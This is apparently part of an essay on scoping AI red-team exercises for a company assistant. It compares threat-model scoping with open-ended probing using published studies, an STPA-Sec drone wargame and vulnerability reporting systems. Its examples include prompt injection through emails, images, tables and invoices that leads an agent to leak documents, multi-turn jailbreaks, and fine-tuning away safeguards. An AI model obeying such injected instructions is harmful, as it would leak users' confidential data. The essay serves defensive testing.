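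Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make a related case from the AI side in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. They distinguish a model from a product, which is an application built to do a particular job, and from a system, which is the product together with its users, monitoring and the engineers who maintain it. They want testers to attack products and systems, with a written specification of what the product must not do.

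One reason is that components that are safe separately can cause harm in combination. Scale AI compares this to household cleaners that are dangerous when mixed. In an example from the paper, an agent may safely create a sensitive image and save it on the user's computer, and its email tool has many safe uses, but emailing that image to the wrong person would be harmful. Testing the image generator or the email tool alone would not reveal the problem.

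Testing only the model can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose an attack takes a thousand attempts, and the product's owner bans suspicious accounts after fifty. The attack would succeed against the model in the lab but probably fail against the system. Wang and colleagues therefore say that attacks on a model behind an API should assume a limited number of queries. If the attacker has the model's weights, they recommend assuming that the attacker can retrain it, since a few rounds of training usually remove its safeguards.

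They also recommend testing safeguards both separately and together. If the example company's mail filter and the vendor's model catch and miss the same malicious emails, the second safeguard adds almost no protection. An end-to-end test would not reveal this duplication, and an open-ended tester would have little reason to look for it.

Wang and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they did not measure how much more a product-level exercise finds. They cite experimental evidence that the choice of attacker changes the result. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over a conversation. They also cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models without regard to where people would use them. Both findings support testing the right target, which a team could do without a component-by-component list.

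### What Microsoft's cases show

Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products might seem likely to settle whether failures come mainly from the model or from the software around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail. Four concern the behaviour of models:

- A model that reads images produced hazardous content when the instruction was in the image.
- A language model helped to automate a scam.
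- The testers examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress.
- They also checked an image generator for gender bias.

In the fifth case, an application that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made video.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate particular lessons and did not count failures by cause. The proportions are therefore unknown, and the cases don't show that models cause four failures out of five.

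The cases do suggest which approach would suit which failure. Anyone who listed the video application's components and checked their versions would have found the old copy of FFmpeg, probably in minutes. A tester typing prompts would be much less likely to find it. The failures involving the distressed user and gender bias require neither an attacker nor a broken component. A team is more likely to think of them by imagining the people who will use the product, which is closer to Microsoft's practice of starting from harms.

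Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often work, which fits the claim that attackers take the easiest route. But if simple attacks are enough, an inventive tester with no list may quickly find a serious weakness, so the time spent on a threat model needs to be justified.

### What crowds find without a list

Public contests come closest to pure open-ended probing, and they can find many problems quickly. In October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers attacked AI systems for two days. The researchers found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST has not published the results, reportedly for political reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the 139 were or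 how many a threat model would have listed in advance.

Reviewing a crowd's findings also takes work. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes how judges at DEF CON's second contest, in August 2024, worked through the weekend to assess every submitted report by hand. Software couldn't do this because people often disagree about what counts as a failure. In a scoped exercise, the company defines failure for each item before testing starts, so it spends the time on planning instead of judging. CSET considers automated tools useful when an exercise has clear bounds, but points out that they can't determine which kinds of failure to look for.

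Some organisers want more from a contest than a list of flaws. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to make people more aware of how generative AI might fail and to put communities' own concerns at the centre. A contest with these aims could succeed without finding any serious vulnerability.

The example company can't invite strangers to attack an assistant full of contracts, but it could invite 40 employees from different departments to spend an afternoon with the test copy, which contains only fictional documents. A lawyer might immediately notice that the assistant has made up a clause, which a security tester could easily miss. But nearly all of the 40 would type into the chat interface, and the altered software package in T6 would go unnoticed until someone checked the build system.

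### What a fair comparison would need

Sinha and colleagues rely on argument and published research, as do Wang and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on their own operations. None of them compared the results of scoped and open-ended testing on the same system.

To do this with the example assistant, researchers could give many teams identical copies and the same number of days, and randomly choose which teams get the threat model. They would have to separate the effect of the threat model from the effect of the other help that scoped testers usually get. If only the scoped teams saw the architecture diagrams and the system prompt, any extra findings might be due to those documents instead of the threat model. Half the teams in each group should therefore get the documents.

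The judges should not know which team submitted a finding. They would merge duplicates and rate each weakness by the harm it could cause, so a team could not win by reporting 50 versions of one harmless jailbreak. They would also need a rule for weaknesses that testers noticed but could not exploit in the time available. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that red-team specifications make clear how to treat such weaknesses. The rule could decide the outcome, because people who work from architecture documents tend to notice many weaknesses they never exploit.

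Researchers could plant known flaws in the assistant to see which teams find them, but the choice of flaws could bias the result. Flaws copied from a STRIDE table would favour the scoped teams. A better test would also count real flaws, including any that every team missed but that were discovered within the following year.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose scoped teams would find a particular flaw 60% of the time and open-ended teams 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each group would have to be about

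n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.

Planting ten flaws in each copy would reduce the number of teams needed, but not tenfold, because a good team will tend to find more of the flaws overall, so its ten results are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the correction used earlier for similar emails gives a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The study would then need about 94 × 1.9 / 10, or 18 teams in each group. If each of the 36 teams spent 30 tester-days, as the example company did, the study would take 1,080 tester-days.

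A single company can run a much smaller version that answers only whether the two approaches find the same weaknesses. Suppose one team works from the threat model and finds 12 weaknesses, while another probes freely and finds 10. If six appear on both lists, the teams have found 16 in total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method gives an estimate of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 weaknesses, so about four remain to be found.

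The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even so, if the two lists shared only one weakness, the company would know that neither approach could replace the other.

### Failures between components

The most serious objection to scoping by component is that the safety of a system's parts does not determine the safety of the whole. Sinha and colleagues, who favour structured scoping, accept this. Individually secure components can interact in ways that make the system vulnerable, and an organisation can build a secure system from insecure components if it uses suitable controls.

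The example assistant could fail in the first way without any attacker. Suppose an employee complains about a strange answer. Someone in support exports a week of conversations from the log store and saves the file in a shared folder so others can help investigate. That night, the indexing program adds the file to the document index. Anyone who then asks the assistant about a colleague may receive passages from that colleague's private conversations.

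The log store let an authorised person export the logs, the index included a file from a shared folder, and the permission check passed because the whole company could open the folder. A team examining these components one at a time might approve all of them. Its threat model lists leaks from the log store and from the index but does not connect them.

The second way matters too. If the model sometimes follows instructions in a stranger's email, a test of the model alone will record a failure. But T1 may be impossible if the email tool requires the employee's approval before sending anything outside the company and the employee reads the request. A company that tested only the model could press its vendor for months for a fix it doesn't need for this threat, though it might need it for others.

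One reply is to write scope items as attack paths, as the company did for T1. This works for combinations that someone has thought of, but the seven components can form 840 ordered sequences of four. Although most are impossible or uninteresting, nobody will check them all. An innocent human action can also create a connection that the drawing lacks, as the mistake with the exported logs did.

A list of threats made beforehand is weakest at covering failures of the AI model itself. Sinha and colleagues observe that ordinary vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a badly set permission, while AI models routinely fail in ways that people do not predict. Some failures appear only in rare situations, and it is often unclear how to look for them.

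This suggests using the component list to decide where to probe freely. A checklist can cover much of the log store, because people have decades of experience with how databases leak. The model, the memory and any tool that acts on the model's output need more open-ended probing. A tester who has an afternoon to try contradictory memories, half-finished requests and emails in three languages may find a behaviour that nobody would have listed in advance.

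### A method that starts from the whole system

STPA-Sec tries to find failures between components systematically. It is a security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst using it goes through four steps:

1. List the losses that the owner cannot accept, and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to those losses.
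2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and components give commands to which others and what information they get back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would create a hazard if someone gave them, or failed to give them, in a particular situation.
4. Work out which attacks could bring those actions about.

For the example assistant, the loss might be a confidential document leaving the company. An unsafe control action would be the orchestration code telling the email tool to send a message the employee did not ask for. The analyst then looks for anything that could cause this, such as an email from a stranger, a false memory, a planted document or an ordinary bug. The component table lists these causes in different places. STPA-Sec groups them under one unsafe command, which makes it easier to see that a confirmation step in the email tool would help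 with all of them.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at the SEI that tried out the method. The imagined system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base's perimeter. One human operator supervised the drones through an AI agent, which used a set of tools, a computer vision model and a flight control system. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified form of the method to design attacks, without knowing how the system worked inside.

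The attackers first had to guess the design. They reasoned that any such system must do five things: plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise and remember what it should report. The defenders' system did all five. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about a system from its purpose, so the example company should assume that strangers may be able to guess that its assistant has an index and a memory.

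Both sides listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. Attackers choose targets by what they want, so a company that estimates the likelihood of an attack from its own priorities can misjudge it. The defenders also missed a hazard that the attackers identified, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

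Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks that aimed to stop a drone from raising an alert about an intruder:

| Attack | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces | Machine-readable tags that identify friendly forces | The attack fails |
| Intruders wear patterns designed to fool the vision model | Training the model on such patterns, or processing the images first | Unclear without a practical test |
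| Intruders create ambiguous signs elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate | None | The attack succeeds |

The third attack does not depend on a broken component. The drone is designed to investigate anything ambiguous, and the attackers use this to draw it away from the real threat.

The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated ten of the 21. Ten attacks succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and leads attackers to consider the whole system. The first conclusion needs qualifying, since the defenders anticipated slightly less than half of the attacks.

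The wargame provides little evidence about how STPA-Sec compares with other methods. It used one scenario, and both sides relied on versions of the same theory. No group worked from a component list or probed freely, so another method might have done better or worse than ten out of 21. Some outcomes were also judgements about what would happen, not results from attacking real drones. Even if we generously treat the 21 attacks as a random sample, the share that defenders miss could be anywhere from about 32% to 72%.

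The wargame is stronger evidence that a careful list will be incomplete than that STPA-Sec produces the best list. The example company could still borrow from STPA-Sec. After finishing the component table, its team could spend a day listing the most dangerous commands the assistant can give and asking what might cause each one.

### Whether the organisation belongs in scope

Majumdar and colleagues think model testing and component-level threat modelling are both too narrow. They describe red-teaming as a way to question a project's assumptions, and they want it to cover seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A red team would ask at inception whether the job needs AI at all, and at retirement what remains in the backups after the company has switched the system off.

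Both questions are useful for the example assistant. A better search page might give employees most of what they want without an email tool, which would remove T1. After the company replaces the assistant, years of conversations could remain in old copies of the log store with no one responsible for protecting them. Testers with 30 days and a working system might not raise either point.

People also change how a system behaves. Majumdar and colleagues mention users who come to rely too much on a system, and staff who see so many false alarms that they stop responding to real ones. They recommend threat models that cover technical and social factors together, as well as behaviour that emerges only when models, tools and people interact. They also want teams to watch for changes in that behaviour after release.

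Many of these questions do not produce a claim that a test can confirm. For example, "employees trust the assistant too much" has no observable proof comparable to a dummy contract arriving in a mailbox. Questions about whether to build the system are better discussed with lawyers and managers before anyone writes code than tested by attacking the finished product.

Some social questions can become scope items, though. The company could recruit 20 employees who have agreed to take part in tests, give them realistic tasks, and see how many notice a changed bank account number in the assistant's answer before using it. This test would reveal more about the harm from T2 than planting another hundred documents. It would also comply with the company's rule against deceiving employees without their consent.

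Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems. The plan's wider scope would probably catch some important mistakes earlier. But it would leave less time for attacks on the same budget, so a company should be wary of letting a broad review replace the narrow tests.

### Whether AI needs its own methods

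Some practitioners doubt that cybersecurity methods suit AI. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, the panellist Gavin Klondike calls AI red-teaming more holistic than traditional red-teaming because it includes safety, ethics and system behaviour. Others want separate reporting centres and reward schemes for AI flaws. If these doubts are justified, testers who work from a component list borrowed from software engineering may concentrate on familiar weaknesses and neglect new ones.

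Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teams adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices without starting over. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly treats AI systems as a type of software in *AI Red Teaming* (November 2024) and says their testing should fit within established software testing.

Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can usually fix an ordinary software flaw with a small code change, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They recommend treating such a weakness as a class and recording each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. The example company would therefore keep prompt injection open as a class indefinitely, but the team could still close the item for T1, which covers one attacker and one route to one harm.

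Shared reporting helps because the same flaw can appear in many products. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had the same one.

A reporting system from 2026 combines the two positions. Its form is new and built for AI, but much of what happens after someone files a report is ordinary cybersecurity practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the system, FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can fill in a standard report about an AI flaw and send it to developers, government agencies and incident databases. They can also send it to VINCE, the SEI's existing platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities. Specialists there can check whether other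 vendors' products have the same flaw and assign it an identifier in the usual catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The example company can make a similar compromise when it scopes its exercise. It can use a component list from software engineering to decide which parts of the system its testers examine, and assign the testing of the model to people who know how models fail.

### Putting surprises back into the list

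The objections so far apply mostly to using a threat model alone. The company partly addresses them by reserving five days for open-ended probing, and how it spends those days affects what it can learn.

At least one of the testers on those days should not have read the threat model. People who have just studied eight threats tend to rediscover them. The company can roughly check its list by seeing which of the fresh tester's findings were already on it. This is somewhat less efficient, since that tester will spend part of the time on weaknesses that colleagues already know about.

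Suppose this tester finds the exported conversations in the index. Deleting the file would solve the immediate problem, but the team should also work out why the export was missing from its threat model. The drawing had no arrow from the log store to the shared folders, because engineers had drawn only what programs do and left out what support staff do. The team adds the arrow, writes a new scope item about exported data, and asks who else copies information from a system into a shared folder. It may discover that the personnel department saves monthly spreadsheets there.

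Majumdar and colleagues recommend that what testers learn about a model should change the assessment of the whole system, and that what the company learns about the system's use should change which model behaviours the testers examine. For example, if the model obeys instructions hidden in tables, the team should check every component that can supply a table. If employees start forwarding supplier invoices to the assistant, the testers should start hiding instructions in invoices.

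The results can also help the company divide its time between scoped and open-ended testing. If the open-ended days keep producing serious findings that the list lacked, the company should increase them from five to perhaps ten and spend longer on the threat model before the next exercise. If they produce only minor variations on known threats for two years in a row, it could move a day or two back to the scoped items. Even then, it should keep some open-ended time, because a new tool or model can suddenly make an old list incomplete.
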